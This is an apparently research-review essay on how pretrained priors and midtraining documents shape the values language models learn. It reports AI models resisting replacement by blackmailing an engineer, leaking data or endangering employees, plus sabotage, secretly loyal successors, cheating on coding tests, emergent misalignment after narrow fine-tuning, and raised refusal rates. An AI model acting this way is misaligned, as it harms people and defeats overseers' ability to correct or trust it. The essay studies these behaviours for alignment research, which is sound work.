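On the language tasks, the students' extra accuracy had to come from pretraining, because their labels came from a weaker model. Burns and colleagues improved the results by adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%. But pretrained knowledge helped least on the task closest to learning values.

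The experiments also showed something like Wentworth's window. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should produce perfect imitation. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which supports the idea that scale improves the prior.

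They warn that the test may be too easy, because the students were pretrained on text by people who were good at these tasks. No such text exists for superhuman abilities. Future models will also have been pretrained on so much human writing that they may imitate human errors more easily than these students imitated the errors of small models.

Later experiments support the claim that pretraining is responsible. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo models. Students from early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors. The ability appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining, and it was stronger in models that represented concepts as simple directions in their internal activity, much like Wentworth's tree neuron. Yao and colleagues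 also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that pretraining can place a student close enough to the right answer for bad labels to move it closer. The improvement stops at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias, so label quality still matters even with a good starting point.

For values, it matters more how a model behaves when the situation changes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models (the students) on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters (the teachers), then tested them on preference datasets from other sources. Students that did well on familiar data often did poorly on the rest. Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning was replacing broadly useful knowledge with patterns specific to one dataset, so they added a penalty for moving the model's internal representations away from their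 pretrained state. This usually helped. In one case, it raised the student's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. In another, the student still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher. The pretrained prior seems to contain some general information about preferences, and ordinary fine-tuning can damage it.

Some methods don't need to be given any labels for the task. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) have a pretrained model label a set of questions. The procedure then repeatedly trains the model on part of the set, relabels the rest and removes contradictions, so that the labels come to predict one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that methods of this kind have matched fine-tuning on correct labels, and attributes their success to the pretrained model, which it describes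 as the best prior available in practice. This is strong support for Millidge, but consistent labels can still be wrong. "Archive bulk mail" would also label the woman's inbox consistently, so the method depends on the intended concept being the most natural one for the pretrained model.

### Good conduct that spreads

If a model already has broad concepts of good conduct, training it to behave well in a few situations should improve its behaviour in many others. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026). They had a language model write conversations that tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve fields, including health and law. Each conversation had written criteria for a good answer. The researchers trained one model with these conversations in place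 of 5% of its usual reinforcement learning data, and compared it with a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and that model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that are impossible to pass without cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

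The trained model refused more often than the comparison model, in 23.9% versus 13.2% of cases on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% versus 1.5% of everyday chats, but this does not fully explain its better results. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on evaluations that used real users' conversations.

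These results fit Millidge's view that a little training can call up a lot of existing knowledge. They don't show how few human judgements are enough, because 5% of a large training run may still be a great many examples, and people had to choose the traits. The experiment also didn't vary pretraining, so it can't show how much of the spread came from pretraining. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that many of the evaluations may depend on the same underlying tendency towards honesty. But across the OpenAI models they examined, the average correlation between different alignment scores was only about 0.11, so a single trait behind good conduct, if there is one, explains only part of how models behave.

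### Bad conduct that spreads

The same breadth can be dangerous. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts, even ones as innocent as "I am bored". Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and the research that followed. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

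A popular explanation is that a model learns to play many characters from its pretraining text, and that later training selects among them. Suppose a model starts with a 99% chance of playing a helpful programmer, who writes insecure code 10% of the time, and a 1% chance of playing a malicious one, who writes it 60% of the time. If the model followed Bayes' rule, each insecure example would multiply the odds of the malicious character by six, and three examples would raise its probability to 69%. The model would also take on that character's other habits, including how it answers someone who is bored. Three examples would be enough only because the model had already learned so much about malicious people in pretraining.

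Zhang and colleagues tested how much the prior determines the outcome. They fine-tuned models on various kinds of narrow bad advice and compared each model's harmlessness on each question with the pretrained model's. On the larger sets of questions, the correlation averaged about 0.3, which means the pretrained scores accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned scores. A model's internal activity on a question, recorded before the fine-tuning, predicted more of that variation, between 20 and 50%. So the prior influences which questions the fine-tuned model answers harmfully, but much depends on the new data or on chance.

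One result from Zhang and colleagues fits the story about characters less well. They also trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question from a chemistry forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Fine-tuning on any data may partly erase earlier safety training, letting patterns from pretraining return. That would be a problem for Millidge's reply, because the misalignment would then come from the pretrained prior, which safety training had been holding back.

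### Villains, selfishness and disagreement

Pretraining text describes villains as well as saints, and emergent misalignment suggests that models learn to imitate both. Defenders of Millidge's view can answer that a model needs to know about villains to judge behaviour well. A model trained only on text about saints wouldn't recognise a fraud and would misunderstand most real people. This is a good argument for a reward model, which only judges behaviour, but a weaker one for an assistant, which also acts. Developers could change the mix of documents, as Tice and colleagues did.

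Ordinary people are also a doubtful model for a powerful system. Most put themselves and their families first, and societies manage this with laws and police, which work because no individual is vastly more capable than everyone else. They might not restrain a powerful system that had picked up human motives along with human knowledge. The best answer to this concern is that a system can know people's motives without sharing them, just as a robot can learn that people want coffee without wanting any itself. But human writing contains few realistic examples of an agent that wants nothing for itself, so later training may have to teach a system to be one.

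Pretrained models also differ from one another in their values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest score to "Love" and a Llama-based one to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. In general, the Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. The study also found this difference in the underlying models before any preference training.

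This difference shows that human text doesn't produce a single prior over values, and that a developer who chooses a base model is also choosing some values. It isn't evidence that either prior is bad, since love and freedom are both good values. Christian and colleagues compared versions of the two families from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" mostly grew with size. This could be partly because larger models put more of their probability on a single answer.

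Millidge accepts that deciding whose values a system should follow is an unsolved problem, but treats it as separate from whether the system can learn those values. That seems right for the inbox, because a model that knows how differently parents treat their mail is better placed to learn this woman's habits than one that knows only the average. The two problems are less clearly separate for a system that has to act for millions of people without being told how to weigh their disagreements.

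### Choices nobody has written about

Human writing also contains little about the choices open to a system more capable than any person. Byrnes explores this with a story about Ev, an imaginary demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to leave many descendants. She gave them a taste for sweet food and an interest in sex, tested them in the Africa of the time and found that they behaved as she had hoped. Then they invented ice cream and contraception. Their drives hadn't changed, but they now had options Ev had never considered.

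Byrnes thinks that an AI system able to make discoveries by itself would change its own situation in the same way. It would keep acquiring ideas and options that its training text didn't contain and its developers hadn't thought of. He grants that a robust motivation to help people could guide it through these changes, but he doubts that training produces one. Here he draws on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that reality corrects beliefs but not goals.

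Part of the optimists' answer is that people already have opinions about many things they can't do, as in the super-plague example. A system can also ask when it is unsure. One reader of Byrnes's review added that language models get a far more detailed account of human wishes than Ev gave her creatures, and that if progress is gradual, developers can add anything they find missing before each new generation. Byrnes replied that experience with models that depend on people for new ideas can't establish how models will behave once they no longer do. He wrote that in 2025, and he admits considerable uncertainty about his pessimism.

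Asking the woman what she wants also has limits. If the assistant proposes a completely new way of running her household, she may have no opinion until she has lived with it. The people whose writing trained the model also couldn't pass on preferences they hadn't yet formed.

### Knowing and acting

Most of Millidge's argument is about whether a system has learned what people value, which it can do without acting on those values. To predict text, a model has to represent what both a thief and a victim want, and it can predict both accurately without adopting the goals of either.

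Experimental evidence supports such a gap. In the study where Llama was trained on risky financial advice, researchers extracted a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the misaligned model's activity as it ran. The misaligned model's score on a test of honesty rose from 46% to 79%, higher than the original model's 56%, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2%. The bad training had evidently left a usable representation of honesty in place and changed how much the model relied on it.

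A control experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues supports this conclusion. They trained a model on the same conversations about good conduct but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven. Practising on situations that called for honesty or caution changed the model's conduct only when the reward depended on those qualities.

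Millidge answers that developers can use the knowledge in a reward model. A reward model only has to judge answers, so knowledge is enough for it to do its job, and it can then train the assistant to act well. He cites a conjecture that reward models usually generalise better than the systems they train. But he concedes that a capable assistant may find answers that its reward model wrongly scores highly, particularly when the assistant is much stronger and nothing restrains its search. A reward model might have learned exactly why the school's message matters, for example, and still give the highest score to a reassuring summary that leaves it out. Millidge also says he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in a system that acts partly from learned habit rather than by planning.

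## How much does changing the learned prior change what a model learns?

The most direct way to test a learned prior's effect is to change it and keep the later training the same. Jagadeesh and colleagues varied only the later training, and Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models, which differ in much more than their starting values. Three studies from 2026 come closer to this test, because the researchers chose some of the text they trained their models on before the usual training in good behaviour.

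### What a model reads about AI

Web text contains many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and research papers that warn of something similar. A base model may draw on this text when developers tell it to act as an AI assistant. To test this, Tice and colleagues trained models on data that differed only in its text about AI. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text.

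One model was trained on ordinary text. Another was trained on text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeats of other documents had replaced it. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

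Each of the test's 4,174 questions describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The team based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and generated synthetic documents that covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the team generated no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

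| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good documents helped about as much on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers. But a textbook on AI safety covers much the same dangers as articles on the subject, and documents less like the test helped less. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the characters a steadfast AI companion, but it did much worse than the targeted documents.

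Random guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect confusion as much as a tendency to choose misaligned actions. It was also the model most likely to pick an option because of its position in the list. But confusion can't explain everything, because another model, trained on the bad documents only in the last 1% of its base training, chose the misaligned action nearly three-quarters of the time.

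All the models then went through the same post-training, on Olmo 3's demonstrations and preference comparisons. The last column of the table gives their scores when they were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good documents.

Bayes' rule gives a rough check on this result. Post-training moved the ordinary model's odds in favour of the aligned action from about 1.2 to 1 to about 2 to 1. If the same data had improved the other model's odds by the same factor, its misalignment rate would have fallen from 9% to 6%, but it stayed at 9%, and without the instruction to be harmless it rose to 13%. Tice and colleagues suspect this is because the safety examples in post-training mostly concern users who ask for something harmful, while their questions concern AI systems that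 deceive people or seek power.

After post-training, the model that had read documents about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary model, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a prior simply set the starting odds. One suggestion is that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has a clear concept of it. Timing also matters, since models that read those documents only late in base training were still worse than the ordinary model after post-training, at about 42%.

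Good documents also worked when they were added late. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the good documents. After post-training it scored 9%, the same as the model trained on ten times as many such documents from start to finish. A developer could therefore change the prior of an existing model without starting again. The extra training lowered average scores on ordinary tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

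This is good evidence that training documents can change a model's answers, since the team varied the documents and little else. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because the models only answered multiple-choice questions, the team trained each version once, and post-training included no reinforcement learning. Two ordinary Olmo models of about the same size scored 8% and 13% on the article questions without any special documents, so a model can get a low score without them. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that when OpenAI trained a larger model on the same kind of documents, they affected its answers to these questions but made no difference on average when it worked as an agent.

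### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Tice and colleagues' documents described what AI systems do. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) asked whether documents could also determine what a model learns from ambiguous data. They first trained a model on synthetic documents about its spec (the developer's written account of how the model should behave), such as memos, blog posts and case studies. They then fine-tuned it on examples of the behaviour.

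In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Those preferences could reflect a concern for affordability, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The researchers took two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B and trained one on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

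The two models learned different values. On questions about art, transport and fashion, the first model consistently preferred the more affordable items. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held on average across four training runs.

In the inbox example, this would be like giving two assistants the same thousand newsletter approvals after one had read that the woman hates clutter and the other that she hates to be bored. The approvals are equally likely under both explanations, so which one each assistant learns depends on what it had read.

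The cheese conversations still mattered, since models that had read the documents but had no cheese training showed the intended values less strongly. This makes sense because the conversations could favour either affordability or patriotism over having no general value, even though they couldn't favour one of the two over the other. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together.

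This is the closest thing to a direct demonstration of the scarcity argument's mechanism, because the examples fit two values and the learned prior determined which one the model learned. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in a different setting, though a small share of conflicting examples was enough to override it.

### From conversations to an email agent

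Li and colleagues then tested a more serious problem. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges in which a user asked something and the model answered well, so they were not much like the test.

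The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgement and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows the average rate of harmful behaviour for two Qwen models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
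| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the combined result. The documents had to do more than break a tie, because these models had already been through ordinary post-training. In a reply under the *Model Spec Midtraining* post, the team explains that they wanted to know whether the method would help finished models, whereas the cheese experiment started from base models. The documents therefore supplied a prior only in relation to the examples that came after them.

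The team also measured how many examples the documents could replace, holding the documents at 41 million tokens and varying the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a given level of good behaviour, so 2,000 examples after the documents would match 80,000 without them. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer plain examples, or about 10 times fewer when the examples included written reasoning.

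The documents' advantage didn't always last. With enough reasoning examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. The theory of priors predicts this, as it did for the two assistants with different estimates of the woman's approval rate. But both versions scored close to zero, so the test can't show whether a difference remains, and Li and colleagues say harder tests would be needed. When the examples had no reasoning, the version without the documents never caught up within the range they tried. One possible reason is that examples with reasoning include why the answer is right, so the model can learn from them some of what the documents would have taught.

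The way the spec was written also mattered. Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that split the rules into many subrules. Both additions improved behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B misused a safety rule to justify doing harm in 20% of cases with the bare list, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. The explanations remove some of the ambiguity about what each rule is for.

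These results cover one kind of misbehaviour, and the savings figures come from a single training run per setting. The Decoder reports that the team had not tested whether the effect persists after reinforcement learning.

### Why Claude 4 turned to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour, training in skills might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left gaps where the model fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible.

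One reason is that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tools, while the scenario gave the model control of an email account. The model may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

A test that varied the AI's name supports this. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had another name than when it was called Claude. The facts of the scenario were the same, so the difference suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character, and that the model had different expectations of AI systems in general. The model still behaved badly fairly often under the name Claude, so the tie to that character didn't fully prevent bad behaviour.

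Kutasov and colleagues then changed those expectations by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI acted in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The stories were not specifically about blackmail or anything else in the tests. This model and a comparison model then received the same chat training, and the one trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

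This shows that the prior affects the outcome, but not that it was the original cause of the blackmail, since good stories might also have helped if a faulty reward had produced it. Kutasov and colleagues' remaining evidence is that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, which it should not have done if that training were the source of the problem. But the runs they describe used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so the improvement is evidence that this part of the training was not to blame, and weaker evidence about training in mathematics or programming.

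The effect grew with more text. A large set of documents about the constitution, together with positive stories, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling at around 350 million tokens. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, so they had probably done more than memorise it. But they hadn't fully adopted it, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they believed themselves. This gap persisted even in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

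In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind researchers found a larger gap between knowledge and behaviour. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about traits it was supposed to have. Their early models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After weeks without success, the researchers found a version of the method that improved behaviour on most of their tests. Training on chat examples alone improved behaviour on all the tests, and adding the documents often improved it further.

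### Three million tokens of advice

Kutasov and colleagues also compared different sets of fine-tuning examples. The obvious choice was scenarios much like those in the test. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning examples | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
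| Scenarios like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in almost the right situation barely helped. An AI that doesn't sabotage a rival might be honest or might not have noticed the opportunity, and its actions look the same in both cases. Answers that gave ethical reasons removed much of that ambiguity.

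The advice examples were less like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet training on them worked as well as training on the near-test scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

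Every row of the table starts from the same model, so the 28-fold reduction in training data reflects how well the examples use the prior, not how good the prior is. Claude Sonnet 4 had presumably read a great deal of ethical argument, and advice that spelled out such arguments may have drawn on that reading better than a long series of refusals did. The quality of the answers was also crucial. When the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, almost as high as with no examples.

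To test whether a better prior would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on the constitutional documents, and two of those were also fine-tuned on examples about harmlessness or Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The versions that started ahead stayed ahead, both on tests of misbehaviour and on questions about the constitution. This is encouraging, but the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

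### What is a prior worth in examples?

Savings like Li and colleagues' 40 to 60 times are attractive because they express the value of a prior in the thing that is scarce. The method is older than its use for values. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) compares two ways of fine-tuning a language model, one of which adds a written description of the task. The idea is to plot each method's score against the number of examples and measure the horizontal distance between the curves. If n₀(s) is the number of examples needed to reach a score s without the prompt, and n₁(s) is the number needed with it, the average saving between a low score l and a high score h is

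saving = 1/(h − l) × ∫ₗʰ [n₀(s) − n₁(s)] ds

On ordinary language tasks, a prompt helped as much as hundreds of training examples, on average. A single sentence can do this because the model has already learned what the words mean.

The number of labeled decisions that a better prior saves depends on the accuracy required. The two assistants started with estimates of 20% and 80%, each with the weight of 20 observations. If the woman approves exactly 80% of proposals, the optimistic assistant is right from the start, while the pessimistic one needs 220 decisions to get within five percentage points of the truth and 1,180 to get within one.

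A model that needs fewer examples may still need as much training text. Li and colleagues' models were trained on 41 million tokens of documents before the first example. If an example is 500 tokens long, 80,000 examples contain about as much text as those documents. Some of what looks like a better prior is therefore more data in another form, though the trade is still worthwhile if documents are much easier to produce than examples.

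*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) found a large gap between training on documents and training on questions and answers, but its comparison can't isolate the benefit of the document format. A model that read 3,000 documents in favour of compassion for animals scored 77% on a test of that value, while one trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The first model also learned from 27 times as much relevant text (5.12 million tokens, compared with 0.19 million), because the second learned only from the short answers.

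The most important limitation is that needing fewer examples doesn't show that the prior is good. The documents about American values would also have reduced the number of examples needed by anyone who wanted a patriotic model, and would presumably have increased the number needed to teach affordability. A prior is only useful relative to a target, and researchers need trustworthy labels to know whether the model has reached it. Such labels were easy to get for blackmail, which nearly everyone agrees is wrong, but would be much harder to get for contested questions on which people's judgements are unstable.

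### Do skills show the same savings?

If changing the prior saved examples only for values, that would be strong support for the claim that priors matter more there. But pretraining saves examples for skills too. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much extra data a network would have needed to do equally well without pretraining. When fine-tuning data were limited, the answer followed a power law:

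data saved = k × (fine-tuning data)^α × (number of parameters)^β

The constants k, α and β depend on what the model learned first and what it has to learn next. Hernandez and colleagues describe pretraining as multiplying the fine-tuning dataset. If α is less than 1, the multiplier shrinks as that dataset grows, which again is how a prior should behave. Larger models gain more from pretraining. They also found that networks trained from scratch on a fixed dataset eventually stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained networks kept improving, but more slowly.

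Midtraining can also prepare a model to learn a skill, though the reported gains vary widely. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model solved 56.5% of a set of mathematics problems after reinforcement learning alone, and 59 to 60% when it had first trained on varied solutions of its own. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), midtraining on text with added reasoning, followed by an early round of reinforcement learning, raised the average score after post-training 3.2-fold. Neither result measures a saving in examples, so they can't be compared directly with the 40- or 60-fold saving that Li and colleagues report.

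A fair comparison would teach one model a skill and a value, with the same amount of preparatory text for each, and count how many fine-tuning examples the text saved in each case. None of the three alignment studies did this. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) suggests another measurement, the "transfer gap", which determines how efficient fine-tuning would be with unlimited pretraining data. If the gap is small, cheap text can replace most of the costly examples. If it is large, developers have to collect more examples however much text they have. Knowing the gap between ordinary text and people's considered judgements would help settle how far Millidge's optimism is justified.

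For now, the clearer difference between skills and values is the price of an example. If a developer needs 80,000 more programming exercises that a machine can mark, a better prior saves some computing time. If people had to check 80,000 examples of good conduct at $1.30 each, the price Banerjee and colleagues give for a simple comparison, the bill would be $104,000. A prior that reduced the number of examples 40-fold would cut the bill to $2,600. If only a few experts can judge the conduct, a developer may not be able to get 80,000 examples at any price.

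## How much later training does it take to override a prior?

After a developer gives a model a good prior, the model still has to learn everything else, from conversation to programming. Baines and colleagues tested how well a prior persists through later training, and in their main experiment 164 conflicting examples were enough to override it.

The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. A clerk can follow a charter, which ranks crews by criteria such as skill and how many voyages they have had that year, and never mentions price. Or a clerk can maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another copy on the same amount of text about clerks who maximise profit.

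Both copies then learned the job from 8,192 examples. In one version of the data, the charter's choice was always also the cheapest crew, so every example fit either motive. In the other, 164 of the examples (2%) contradicted the documents the model had read. The table shows how often each model acted on the motive in its documents when tested on cases where the two motives led to different choices.

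| Documents | Ambiguous examples only | With 164 conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Clerks maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

The profit-maximising model held out better, perhaps because its pretraining text already contained plenty of reasons to save money.

The prior seems less fragile than a comparison of 190 million tokens with 164 examples suggests. The other 8,028 examples gave no information about which motive was right, and all 164 pointed the same way. The charter model's odds went from 9 to 1 in favour of the charter to about 9 to 60, a shift by a factor of 60. The woman's single refusal to have the school's message archived shifted the assistant's odds by a factor of 49. A Bayesian learner that gave each conflicting example that much weight would have favoured the other motive after the first one. The comparison is rough, because a rate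 of choices is not the same as a degree of belief, but the model seems to have kept to its prior for longer than such a learner would.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. In this run, 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured the cheapest crew and the rest were ambiguous. If those were the only two hypotheses, the conflicting examples would cancel out and the prior would determine the outcome. But this mixture removed most of the documents' effect. The model may have learned that clerks follow neither motive consistently, which fits the mixture better than either hypothesis.

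The 164 examples changed the charter model's choices but had little effect on its answers in conversation. When questioned, it gave correct answers about the charter's clauses and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as the model trained only on ambiguous examples. The two models differed when they had to choose, and the difference grew when following the charter meant giving up more. A developer who only interviewed the models would probably have missed this difference.

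Judging by how often annotators disagree, real preference datasets contain far more than 2% errors. Random errors mostly cancel out, but these 164 examples all favoured the same rival motive.

Baines and colleagues tried up to a billion tokens of documents and found that adding more only weakly increased resistance to the conflicting examples. They ran most settings only once, in a simple fictional world, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones the study copied.

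### Rules that the examples leave out

A developer might also hope that documents will teach a model rules that later training never demonstrates. The charter had seven clauses for choosing a crew, and Baines and colleagues described all seven in the documents. This time every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but the examples used only five of the clauses, leaving out a weekly limit on voyages and a preference for crews that had deferred more often.

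The models learned the five demonstrated clauses whether or not they had read the documents. On the two clauses that weren't demonstrated, the documents alone raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. Even 53% is too low for a safety rule. The gain shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions, so some of what looked like an understanding of the charter had come from demonstrations inside the documents.

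They got a worse result with an imaginary programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Fine-tuning made the models better at using the rules it demonstrated but worse at using the others. This may be because a thousand programs that never use a rule are weak evidence that programmers don't use it.

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence even without conflicting data. For this test, Baines and colleagues used a different model, Gemma 4, and rewarded it for correct assignments in ambiguous cases. After supervised fine-tuning on such cases, the charter documents had produced an uplift of 34% in charter choices. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the uplift was 8%, and models with and without the documents mostly chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing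 often used ideas from the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew. The team could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

### Training on unrelated tasks

Most of what a model learns after midtraining has little to do with any particular value. Researchers at OpenAI tested the effect of this kind of training on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, programming and other questions. They left out safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect or added to it.

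The copies still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, though by less than in the original study. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. On five of seven chat tests, it made little difference whether a model had read about good or bad AI. On the other two, the good documents reduced blackmail, but the bad ones led to better answers about concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

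The reasoning training left the difference on the multiple-choice questions in place, so it may not have erased the prior. The documents may never have had much influence on behaviour less related to their subject. On the chat tests, training on either set of documents gave results at least as good as training on neither, which the researchers think could be because both sets made AI misbehaviour more prominent. They tested only one kind of document, added at one stage, and suggest that other kinds, larger amounts or earlier training might work better.

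*Alignment midtraining for animals* tested more directly how well a prior survives unrelated training. The researchers fine-tuned the two models from the comparison above on ordinary instructions. One had been trained on documents about compassion for animals, and the other on questions and answers about it. The table gives their scores on the same test of compassion.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
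|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead fell from 36 points to 6, and then to a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The other model's score rose during the same training, so the smaller lead doesn't mean that the compassion itself vanished. The researchers suspect that the score rose because the ordinary instructions differed in structure from their own questions and answers. In a separate experiment, documents about animals also made a model more compassionate towards people, and that effect did survive the fine-tuning.

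Tice and colleagues found that their documents' effects lasted through post-training. The animal researchers suggest that their own results may differ because they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models. The animal researchers also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and a test of only 26 questions.

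### Preferences with little contrast

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the values that small Llama and Qwen models picked up during post-training, first on demonstrations and then on preference comparisons. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

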